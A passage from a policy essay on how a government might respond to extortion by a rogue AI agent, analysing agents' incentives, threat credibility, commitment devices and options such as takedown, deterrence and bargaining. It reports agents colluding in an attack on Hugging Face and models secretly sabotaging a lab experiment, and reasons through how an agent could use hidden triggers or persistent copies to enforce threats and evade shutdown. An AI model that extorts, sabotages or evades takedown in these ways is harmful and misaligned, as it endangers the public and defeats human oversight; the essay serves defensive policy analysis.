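One agent's threat would also harm other agents. After hijackings that included Flight 49, American airports began screening every passenger. A government threatened by an AI might similarly require hosting companies to verify every customer's identity, which would expose agents that had never threatened anyone. The Hugging Face attack has already prompted demands that go beyond the agents involved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine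 AI misbehaviour, including whether different copies of a model colluded.

Suppose 1,000 hidden agents each earn $50,000 a month and have a 2% chance of being taken down each month. If one agent's threat leads governments to search harder and the chance doubles to 4%, each of the others can expect to earn $1.25 million less. Their combined loss is about $1.25 billion, or 250 times the $5 million ransom that the agent making the threat hopes to collect.

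Whether this would restrain the threatener depends on how much the other agents matter to it. Copies working towards a shared goal would have a strong reason to avoid the loss, but an agent earning only for itself would have none. The quiet agents might benefit from tipping off the police about a threatener, although nobody has seen AI agents do this.

Some agents do seem to take other agents into account. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack were generally inclined to help their "peers", even at some risk to their own tasks. This loyalty could discourage an agent from making a threat that would harm the group. It could also lead one agent to make a threat on behalf of the rest, if the agents expected to share the benefits and only the sender was likely to be caught.

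### A mixed population

Even if most rogue agents gain by staying quiet, a government has to worry about the exceptions. If 1,000 agents are running and each has a 0.1% chance of making a threat in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. With 10,000 agents, a threat is almost certain. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* describes a scenario in which the agents are far less peaceful than this.

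That calculation assumes that agents behave independently, but copies of the same model may behave alike. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a model working in an AI laboratory had objected to an experiment and could secretly sabotage it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one of 20. The other ten models never did so in 200 combined runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models, partly because they developed the scenario using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Sabotage also differs from extortion, but the results suggest that the risk may depend as much on which model escapes as on how many copies are running.

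A clean record in 200 runs is also consistent with a true rate of exceptions of up to about 1.5%, or up to 15 agents in a population of 1,000. Agents in the same situation can make different choices. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, but in one case quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, an agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

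Some exceptions would come from human instructions. A person could order an agent to extort a government and then lose control of it. The agent might keep sending demands even if nobody could still open the wallet it named. Other exceptions could result from mistakes. JadePuffer's agent demanded money for records that it had made impossible to recover, so an agent's threat is not good evidence that it has worked out how to benefit.

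A ministry that receives a threat is therefore unlikely to be dealing with a typical rogue agent, because agents that earn money quietly have no reason to threaten anyone. The sender is more likely to be cornered, mistaken, following someone's orders or pursuing an unusual goal. The difference matters when deciding whether to pay. A cornered agent may have good reason to stop if the police leave it alone, but an agent still following the orders of someone who has lost control of it may continue after the ministry pays, unless those orders included a reason to stop.

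## Could a rogue agent make such a threat credible?

In late 2026, a rogue agent would find it easier to back up a threat to computer systems than a biological threat. The best AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in well-protected computers largely by themselves, but making a biological weapon still takes a laboratory and people to work in it. Even an agent that could carry out its threat would have trouble proving it without helping the government prepare. Its promise not to attack if its demands were met would be even less credible, because it may not control its own copies.

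### What AI adds to biological work

Anthropic sorts its models by how much they could help with chemical and biological weapons. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with "CB-2" capabilities could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. In September 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and judged, with some uncertainty, that it fell short of CB-2. Anthropic had already found the CB-2 judgment much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic also treats the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so a model no longer has to be among the most powerful to give this much help.

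OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Its top rating, "Critical", is for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological weapon from start to finish through connected equipment without human intervention. An agent with no human helpers would need the second ability, and OpenAI has not concluded that GPT-6.2 has it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside evaluation, describes a highly capable model but no sudden jump, with better results than earlier models on some tests and worse results on others.

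These ratings mostly measure how much a model could help a person. A rogue agent has plenty of the knowledge that an untrained terrorist lacks, but it would need people to do the physical work, and any of them might make a mistake, back out or go to the police.

Laboratory work also takes time, and faster computers do not shorten it. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* explains that designing a new protein to bind to a chosen target used to take engineers months. AI has shortened the computing part to days or weeks, but laboratory testing still takes weeks. Those times are for legitimate researchers with proper equipment, and an agent working in secret would probably be slower. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself. The test used a simulated laboratory and harmless stand-ins for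 the organisms, so it cannot establish what an agent could do in a real laboratory.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results of Anthropic's November trials of Mythos 5.2, in which teams worked with the model on research problems. One problem concerned bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants who worked on it, 13 thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with the weaker Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as treating small variations on existing work as new. An agent with the same weakness might overrate its own plan and sincerely make a threat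 it could not carry out.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have changed its mind. MCNAIR's independent *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that its reviewers knew of dated from May, about three months before Mythos 5.1 came out. A ministry should therefore treat these ratings as informed judgments that could quickly go out of date.

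They also assume that somebody is watching how people use the model. In September, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Anthropic could block them because they were using its service, but it would have no such control over a rogue agent that ran its own copy of a model on rented servers.

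The copy would also run without the separate filters that a company puts around its model, leaving only the model's own training to make it refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with those filters off and found that it rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request, even without the filters. Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

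For the ministry in the invented case, the most useful question is who did the laboratory work. The ministry has good reason to doubt the threat if the agent claims to have done the work alone. Naming a plausible group of human partners makes the threat easier to believe, but it also gives the police people to look for.

### What AI adds to attacks on infrastructure

Software can attack other software without human help, so cyberattacks avoid the laboratory problem. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The GPT-6.2 models have the same rating.

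Criminals and state-backed hackers already use weaker forms of this automation. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning issued on December 5, describes "largely automated" campaigns since at least October against several infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The title sounds more dramatic than the warning because an executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

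Much of the warning concerns ARTEX, a free AI tool for testing network defences. Attackers adopted it within weeks of its release in July. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) explains that the operator of such a tool sets a goal, and the software splits it into steps, carries them out, reads the results and chooses what to do next, often against many organisations at once. One Chinese group using ARTEX sometimes gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. An earlier FBI alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), lists energy and healthcare among the targeted sectors and warns that attackers now need little technical skill.

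In every campaign documented so far, according to The Hacker News, people still chose the targets and oversaw the attacks. America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but gave no count and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. It also found that the AI tools use familiar methods, only faster. In another Chinese campaign, the attackers targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine, a success rate below 5%.

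The FBI warning describes break-ins and stolen data. Neither the warning nor the reports on it describe an AI agent cutting off electricity or water. To cause a lasting blackout, an attacker would have to reach the equipment that controls the power supply and keep engineers from restoring power, which is much harder than copying files. A threat to break into a utility's computers would therefore be easy to believe in December 2026, but a threat to leave a country without power for weeks would need much better evidence.

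### What proof gives away

An extortionist that proves its capability well enough to rule out a bluff also reveals information that can help the defender. How much it helps depends on the kind of threat.

| Threat | What good evidence can reveal | What the defender can do with it | What may remain unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Where the material came from | Look for the thief and the device | That the device works |
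| Biological | Which organism the sender has | Prepare tests and treatment, if they exist | That the sender has enough of it and can spread it |
| Cyber | How the attacker got in | Close the opening and look for it elsewhere | That the attacker can cause lasting damage |

A hidden bomb stays dangerous after its owner has proved that it exists, because a city can't be made immune to an explosion. Providing the proof mainly puts the owner at risk, as the Wilmington thief learned. If the threat is a disease, proof can help doctors recognise the first cases sooner, though that may help little if there is no treatment. If the threat is an attack on a computer system, one convincing demonstration can end it, because engineers may be able to fix the flaw it exploited.

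Attacks also leave traces that help people other than the victim. The FBI published about 100 internet addresses and other signs of the recent attacks so that organisations could check their own records, though it cautioned that an address may since have passed to somebody harmless. It also advised organisations to have their systems cut off stolen accounts automatically, because these attacks move faster than staff can react. An agent that demonstrated its methods on one power company would therefore help the others defend against them.

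A little arithmetic shows when proof is still worth giving. Suppose that paying would remove the threat completely, let b be the ministry's belief that the threat is real, and let L be the loss. The most the ministry should pay is then b × L. Proof raises the belief to b′ but lets the ministry prepare, which lowers the loss to L′. Proof strengthens the agent's position only if

b′ × L′ > b × L.

If the ministry initially puts the chance of a $10 billion outbreak at 0.1%, it should pay at most $10 million. If the agent's proof raises that estimate to 50% but also lets the ministry prepare and halve the loss, the limit rises to $2.5 billion. Proof would leave the agent worse off only if preparation prevented more than 99.8% of the loss. That is plausible for a flaw that engineers can fix in an afternoon, but much less so for a disease.

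Cyber threats are the hardest to make credible, though they are the ones an AI agent is best able to carry out. An agent that knew of several security flaws could reveal one, but the government would have no way to tell how many others it knew of. With a biological threat, the danger for the agent is that the government will search for it. A government that thinks a $5 billion loss is at stake can justify a far larger search than one that thinks it is probably dealing with a crank.

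Accidents make weak evidence of an attacker's abilities look stronger. Skinner notes that outages had disrupted Microsoft services and several federal agencies in the weeks before the FBI's warning, and that officials blamed most of them on technical faults. Anybody could have claimed to have caused one, so a claim made afterwards proves very little unless it contains details that only the attacker could know.

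### Can software bind itself?

Even if the ministry believed in the agent's capability, the commitment problem would remain. Software seems well suited to binding the agent to its threat, because a simple program does what its code specifies even when the result is pointless or self-destructive. But the agent also has to let the ministry see that it is bound.

The most obvious device is an automatic trigger. The agent could claim that a separate program will start the outbreak on the tenth day unless the ministry pays, or as soon as the police seize its servers. The second version could carry out the threat even after the agent had been completely shut down. The ministry would have to verify that the trigger exists, that it is connected to something harmful, and that the agent cannot switch it off. But inspecting the trigger would mean finding it, and then the police could disable it. The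 agent therefore has good reason to hide a real trigger, which would leave the ministry unable to distinguish it from an invented one.

Even if the trigger is real, the agent must be able to cancel it after payment but not before, and the ministry would have to be sure of both. If the agent can cancel it at any time, it is not bound to attack after a refusal, and if nobody can cancel it, paying is useless. A trigger might also go off by mistake, for example when a hosting company closes an account over an unpaid bill. That risk makes the agent more dangerous but doesn't give the ministry a better reason to pay.

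An agent could instead leave a copy of itself with fixed instructions to attack after a refusal. The copy might not attack, because a language model does not follow instructions as reliably as a timer does. Copies of the same model can make different choices in the same situation, as happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the sabotage simulation. For the threat to be credible, the ministry would need to know that the copy exists, that it has the means to cause the harm, that nobody can change its orders, and that it would obey them. Without access to the copy, the ministry could not test whether it would obey.

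The agent could open itself to inspection by sending the ministry its code and weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a language model responds. Researchers cannot reliably predict a model's choices by reading its weights, but the ministry could run the model and see what it does after a refusal. If the model never attacked in 200 trials, the true attack rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean an expected loss of up to $150 million if the harm is worth $10 billion. If the model attacked every time, the ministry would have strong evidence that the agent was willing to carry out its threat, provided the model did not recognise the trials as tests.

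The ministry would also have to check that the model it received is the one making the threat. An agent could send a version of itself that would carry out the threat while running one that would not. Some chips can issue a signed statement of which program they are running, but the statement does not cover copies on other machines or the systems the program is connected to. Sending the weights would also help the police, who could study how the agent finds servers and what persuades it to stop.

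The device that economists have studied most closely is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain (the shared ledger that records cryptocurrency payments) that moves money automatically when set conditions hold. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues point out in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (2025) that such contracts let software agents make credible commitments, which can make extortion easier. Their scheme is unusual because the extorter threatens to reward somebody.

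Suppose a shop earns $10,000 a month if its rival keeps prices up and $6,000 if the rival cuts them. The rival earns $10,000 by keeping prices up and $9,000 by cutting them, so it has no reason to cut. An outsider threatens to give the rival $1,500 for cutting its prices unless the shop pays a fee. With that reward, the rival would earn $10,500 by cutting, so it would cut, and the shop would lose $4,000. The shop should therefore pay any fee below $4,000. But if the shop refuses, the outsider would rather keep its $1,500, so the threat works only if the outsider cannot change its mind. A contract that already holds the money prevents it from doing so.

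In this example the shop can inspect the contract and see that the money is there. A ministry could do the same if an agent deposited money that it would forfeit by backing down. Unlike the contract in Schelling's car-sale example, this one would not need a court to enforce it. But a contract can move only the money it holds, and it has no way to detect an outbreak, so somebody would have to report whether the agent had attacked. The agent might control whoever reported. It might also own the account that receives the forfeited money, in which case backing down would cost it nothing. If the accounts were under false names, the ministry could rarely rule out either trick.

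All four devices have the same problem. The ministry can read a contract or a piece of code, but its doubts are about things outside the code, such as a laboratory, a hidden server or the true owner of an account. Carrying out part of the threat would be more convincing, and Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists this as an option for a threatener, but it is hard to cause only part of an epidemic.

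### Does it help to predict the other side?

Baumann also asks how a threat works between parties who can foresee each other's actions. In his example, Alice and Bob are programs that can read each other's code perfectly, and each has $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it.

Perfect prediction does not determine whether Bob is safe, because both outcomes are consistent. If his code refuses every threat, Alice can see that she has nothing to gain, and she leaves him alone. But it is just as plausible that Alice's code always presses the button after a refusal, in which case Bob can see that he will lose everything unless he pays. Baumann concludes that even this special case has no obvious solution, and that it is unclear whether better prediction on both sides favours the threatener or the victim.

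Baumann then considers unequal powers of prediction. An advanced AI might foresee what people will do while remaining opaque to them. He reports an argument that the worse predictor gains from this, though most people would expect the AI to have the upper hand. Suppose the agent can read the ministry's intentions but the ministry cannot read the agent's. Only the ministry then benefits from moving first, because only its commitment is visible to the other side. If the ministry firmly decides to refuse all threats, the agent can see this and has no reason to send a letter. If the agent firmly decides to attack after a refusal, the ministry cannot see this and may refuse anyway, leaving the agent committed to an attack that costs it $20 million and brings in nothing.

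The argument is sound, but it requires the ministry to be truly committed to refusing. A perfect predictor would know if officials were going to abandon their announced policy when the deadline came. It could also compare 50 governments and threaten the one most likely to pay, an option the two-player example leaves out. And a policy of refusal deters only an agent that takes it into account. An agent that misjudges its chances, or is following old orders, may send the threat anyway. If that agent is also bound to attack if refused, and the ministry still refuses, the result is the outbreak that both would rather avoid.

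Whether the threat is credible also depends on how the agent makes decisions. An agent that considers only what its next action will cause may be unable to commit itself to an attack that would set back its own goals, and Baumann suggests that victims might be able to ignore its threats. Philosophers have described "updateless" agents, which follow whatever policy would have been best to adopt before they learned anything about their situation. An updateless victim might disregard any evidence that made a threat more credible. Nobody knows whether either description fits an agent built on a language model, and the experiments on blackmail and shutdown suggest that its behaviour may vary with the wording of its instructions.

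For now, neither side can come close to predicting the other perfectly. Baumann's most practical advice is that each side should respond only to signals that would be hard to fake, since both the threatener and the victim want to look determined whether or not they are.

### Who can promise for every copy?

Even if the ministry believes that the agent can and would cause the outbreak, it still needs assurance that complying would prevent one. A copy of the agent that never saw the bargain has no particular reason to honour it.

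Digital signatures solve a small part of this problem. The sender creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anybody may see. Only somebody with the private key can produce a signature that matches the public one. If the signatures on the first threat and a later promise both match the same public key, the ministry knows that both messages came from someone with the private key. It can then ignore impostors who try to collect the ransom.

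An agent's cryptographic signature does not show how many other copies of the agent exist or whether they obey the one that signed. If every copy has the key, one can sign a promise and another can sign a new demand the next day. If only one copy has it, the rest can make new keys in a fraction of a second. A ministry that received a letter with an unfamiliar signature could not tell whether it came from a disobedient copy or an impostor. Change Healthcare's owner faced a similar problem with human criminals when a second gang demanded money for the same stolen data.

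The number of copies matters a great deal. Suppose each copy that could cause the harm has a small chance, h, of ignoring the deal, and that each decides independently. The chance that all n copies honour it is

(1 − h)ⁿ.

If each copy has a 1% chance of attacking even after payment (h = 1%), the chance that none attacks is about 90% with 10 copies, 37% with 100, and 0.004% with 1,000. With 100 copies, paying would therefore leave a 63% chance of at least one attack. These figures treat the copies as independent, but copies of the same model would probably behave more alike, which could make the group either more reliable or uniformly treacherous. A deal with a ministry would need every agent to comply. The agents on the unauthorised message board organised themselves in large numbers, but hundreds of them never joined the attack on Hugging Face.

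The ministry needs promises only from the copies that could cause the harm. If the threat depends on material in one freezer, it needs a promise from whoever controls the freezer. The agent could hand the material over, but Jenkins's warning about nuclear devices would apply, because the agent could then no longer enforce anything it had received in return. Knowledge of a flaw in a power company's software is harder to surrender, because every copy may have it. The agent could reveal the flaw and let engineers fix it, but the ministry still wouldn't know whether the copies knew of another.

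ARTEX shows how little control anyone has over software once it has spread. Its developer removed it from GitHub on October 8. The Hacker News reported that a survey of the internet up to November 24 found 8,427 publicly reachable control panels for the tool, and that 7,596 of them (90%) had first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate security testers. People install ARTEX themselves, whereas a rogue agent would make its own copies and might keep better track of them. But if other people or agents had made copies without telling it, the agent would have the same difficulty as the developer in recalling every copy.

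An agent might demonstrate some control by shutting down, at an agreed hour, all the copies that the police know about. The ministry would learn that those copies obey, but not whether an undetected copy would, and an undetected copy would be the best placed to break the deal.

### One real threat among ten thousand

This assumes that officials have time to study each message. AI also makes it easy to send thousands of false threats, which changes how much officials should believe any one of them.

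Suppose exactly one of the threats a ministry receives is real, and officials cannot tell which. Each threat has a 1% chance of being real if there are 100 of them, and a 0.01% chance if there are 10,000. Suppose also that the real threat will lead to an outbreak costing $10 billion unless the ministry pays $5 million, and that paying would certainly prevent it.

| Threats received | Chance that any one is real | Expected loss from ignoring one | Cost of paying all of them |
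|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | $100 million | $500 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | $10 million | $5 billion |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | $1 million | $50 billion |

Paying each sender $5 million would cost less than the outbreak if there were 100 threats, or even 1,000. With 10,000 threats, it would cost five times as much as the outbreak, and no single letter would justify the payment. Recipients couldn't distinguish an agent with a real weapon from the hoaxers by an unsupported letter, so the agent could expect no payment without providing evidence.

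To stand out, a real threat would have to pass a test that hoaxes fail. Suppose only one of 10,000 threats is real. If a test let the real one through and stopped 99% of the hoaxes, about 100 hoaxes would remain, and a threat that passed would have about a 1% chance of being real. To raise that chance to 50%, the test would have to stop all but one of the 9,999 hoaxes. A large number of hoaxes therefore forces a real extortionist to offer much stronger proof, and so to reveal more about its weapon and itself.

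Baumann considers a related case in which several extortionists threaten the same victim, each trying to make a worse threat than the others. He tentatively thinks this would work against them, because a victim who cannot satisfy everybody has more reason to refuse everybody. But he also warns that some of them are more likely to carry out their threats if the victim cannot meet all their demands.

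Hoaxes make a real threat harder to find without making it any less dangerous to the public. If ten specialists can each assess ten messages a day, they will get through 1,000 before the agent's ten-day deadline. If there are 10,000 messages and one is real, they have a one-in-ten chance of reaching it in time. They could go faster if they found that one sender had written most of the messages and set those aside together. They would have to be careful, though, because an agent with a real weapon might have sent some of the hoaxes too.

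## What responses are open to a government threatened by an AI agent?

A government that receives a threat like the one in the invented case can refuse, try to shut the agent down, threaten it in return, or bargain with it. It can also combine these responses, for example by refusing in public while the police look for the agent's servers.

| Response | What it assumes | What it costs | Main risk |
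|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The threat is probably empty, or refusing will discourage others | Nothing, if the agent is bluffing | The agent carries out the threat |
| Takedown | The police can find every copy that could do the harm | A search, and perhaps disruption for other users | A surviving copy carries out the threat |
| Counter-threat | The agent notices punishment, cares about it and can avoid it | Little, until the government has to act | The agent has nothing left to lose |
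| Bargain | Each side can check that the other is keeping the deal | Money, or toleration of the agent | The agent grows stronger and asks again |

### Refusing to pay

The American policy of refusing terrorists' demands began with President Nixon's answer to a question in March 1973. Members of the Palestinian group Black September were holding diplomats in Khartoum, Sudan, and demanding, among other things, the release of the man who had killed Robert Kennedy. Asked about giving in to blackmail, Nixon said "we cannot do so and we will not do so". The gunmen heard the news and within hours murdered two Americans and a Belgian. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) describes how this reply about one case became general policy.

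Supporters of the no-concessions policy argue mainly that it deters kidnappers. Brian Jenkins has doubted this since the 1970s, when his team at RAND studied hostage cases in nine countries and found little correlation between how a government negotiated and whether more kidnappings followed. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, suggests that kidnappers may not know the policy or may not believe it. In the 1980s, for example, the United States secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. Kidnappers may also not care about the policy, because hostages bring them publicity and protect them from attack even if nobody pays. He thinks that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups matters most, because kidnappings decline where the police do this.

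Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, reached the opposite conclusion. They sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, then modelled the number of kidnappings over time, allowing the underlying rate to change. Between 2001 and 2013, terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

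The two findings could both be largely right, because Jenkins asks whether a country's policy protects its own citizens, while Brandt and colleagues ask whether successful kidnappings lead to more of them. If kidnappers who hear of a ransom seize whichever foreigners they can reach, a country that refuses to pay will suffer all the harm from refusing but share the benefit with every other country. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a country that is collapsing may have both more kidnappings and more ransoms.

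New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* counted 225 American hostages since 2001, compared with 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken, and attributed most kidnappings to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The totals alone can't show whether refusing to pay deters kidnappers, because they don't account for how many people from each country were within reach.

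The harm to the hostages is clearer. According to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, eight in ten hostages from the European Union held by jihadist groups went free, compared with one in three Britons and one in four Americans.

A rogue agent that wants money should be easier to discourage than these kidnappers. It has little use for publicity, so it has no reason to make a threat if it expects a refusal. It would probably know the policy, since language models are trained on a great deal of news, but it would also know about the arms sold to Iran. START's *Concessions to VEOs do not increase VEO attacks* (2012), a review of research on violent extremist organisations, calls the evidence inconclusive. It describes a model in which concessions work against groups that avoid risk but not against groups that accept it. A cornered agent would probably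 accept risk, so by that logic a concession is unlikely to work. But refusing a catastrophic threat is much riskier than refusing a kidnapper, and hard to justify if an outbreak is likely.

Some governments require refusal by law. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 barred state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware gangs. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by all public bodies and by operators of critical infrastructure. Other companies could still pay but would have to tell the government first.

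A payment ban takes the decision away from frightened officials, and an agent can read the law to confirm that payment is prohibited. But a parliament that feared an epidemic could repeal the ban within days. The ban also applies only to money, so a government could obey it and still give the agent the protection it demanded, for example by having police leave its accounts open.

### Taking the agent down

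In the invented case, police who know about all four hosting companies can ask them to close the agent's accounts at the same moment. This might not be possible with an agent that had spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if such an agent threatened the survival of its government or the well-being of humanity. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

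One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody knows how many computers would fail. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse inside it about tenfold, and data centres may be particularly well shielded. The pulses could also wreck the power grid, and other nuclear states might mistake the launches for an attack and retaliate with their own weapons.

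Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the agent to spread and work together, but the internet has no single off switch. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The largest network operators could stop telling other networks how to reach them. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The government could disable the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of this system, nine of them American and the rest from allied countries, so Vermeer thinks this may be the more practical choice. But many networks keep temporary copies of the directory, and an agent could use the numerical addresses directly.
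- Engineers could physically disconnect the network. There are more than 1,000 sites where networks exchange traffic and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, besides satellites and private links. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection impossible in the time available.

Any of these would disrupt banks, hospitals and emergency services without removing the agent from the machines it was already running on. The people trying to remove it would also have to coordinate without the internet.

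The third option is to release other software against the agent. Vermeer's "digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the agent needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the agent and delete them. It could run on whole data centres, while the agent might have to rely on machines it had broken into. But the restrictions that kept the hunter under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the agent. Vermin that nobody could recall would themselves be rogue software, but Vermeer treats an off switch as desirable but optional, since the agent might find the switch and use it.

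Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable. He thinks specialised AI has the best chance, but it is still highly speculative. He recommends agreeing on plans with other countries before a crisis, so that each can act locally, and putting most of the effort into prevention.

These options are even less suitable against an extortionist. If an agent threatens a blackout, firing an electromagnetic pulse may cause one. If it threatens an outbreak, doctors will need working communications. An internet shutdown could also set off an automatic trigger, or prevent the agent from cancelling one. Vermeer deliberately leaves out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, which are much more likely to be useful against an agent like the one in the invented case.

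### What officials chose in exercises

In spring 2025, RAND began a series of two-hour exercises about an attack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. The participants first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

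In the first half, the response participants wanted depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue agent had done it, they wanted China's immediate help in containing the agent. They could not easily do both, so they looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have broken into.

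All four groups wanted to strike back once they knew the attackers were AI agents, but they were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four wanted to cooperate with China and suggested setting up a private channel for this in advance. They thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down selected machines, many of which belong to private companies or come from abroad. In two runs, participants disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines, because people might also wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

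The agents in this scenario made no demands and did not communicate, so participants never had to decide whether to comply. They had to guess at the agents' motives, and said they needed a better understanding of how a rogue agent might think. Only about a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts. The results are therefore better evidence of what informed people notice under pressure than of what a government would do.

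RAND has run related exercises since. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) put 119 people through ten runs of a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In their scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and then an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download. The officials had not agreed in advance on what would count as a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was.

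### Threatening the agent in return

A government could warn the agent that it will be punished for making or carrying out a threat. Deterrence needs an adversary that can notice the warning, weigh the costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), argues that a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to respond in this way. Once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may have little effect.

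This seems too pessimistic about the agent in the invented case. The agent offers to drop its demand for money if the police leave it alone, which is some evidence that it can notice a takedown, would change its plans to avoid one, and so would respond to punishment. However, an agent following old instructions might send the same message without being able to change course.

The larger difficulty is finding a punishment that would make enough difference. Take the agents in the earlier example, which earn $50,000 a month and face a 50% monthly chance of takedown after making a threat. If the government promises to search hard enough to raise that chance to 90%, an agent's expected future income after making a threat falls from $100,000 to about $56,000. A hidden agent would already lose $2.4 million by making a threat, so another $44,000 hardly matters. The agent that the police are closing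 in on would need a 2.9% chance of a $5 million ransom, up from 2%, for the threat to be worthwhile.

Deterring the attack itself is a separate problem, and Lessing's point about traffickers who expect punishment anyway applies here. Suppose the agent values its survival at $20 million and would certainly be destroyed if it caused an outbreak. If it has an even chance of surviving by holding back, the threat of destruction adds $10 million to the cost of attacking. If the police have a 95% chance of destroying it even when it holds back, the threat adds only $1 million. A government therefore loses most of its power to deter an agent that expects to be destroyed whether or not it attacks.

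A government might get around this by promising to store a switched-off copy of the agent if it surrenders and to delete the agent if it attacks. The difference would matter only to an agent that cared about being switched on again and trusted the government to keep the copy. Deleting one copy may also not punish an agent that cares only that some copy keeps running.

Generous and colleagues point out that AI models learn from public discussions of how to detect and counter them, which they compare to giving war plans to an enemy. A deterrent has to be public to work, so a government would need to announce the punishment without revealing how it would find the agent.

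### Striking a bargain

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model of war to conflicts between people and AI systems. Two sides are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the fighting destroys a share d. If A's chance of winning is p, the two sides can expect

A: p(1 − d), and B: (1 − p)(1 − d).

If war would destroy a fraction d of what two sides are fighting over, their expected shares from fighting add up to 1 − d, so peace leaves an extra d to share. For example, if each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the total, each expects 0.4 from fighting. Both would therefore do better with any division that gives each more than 0.4.

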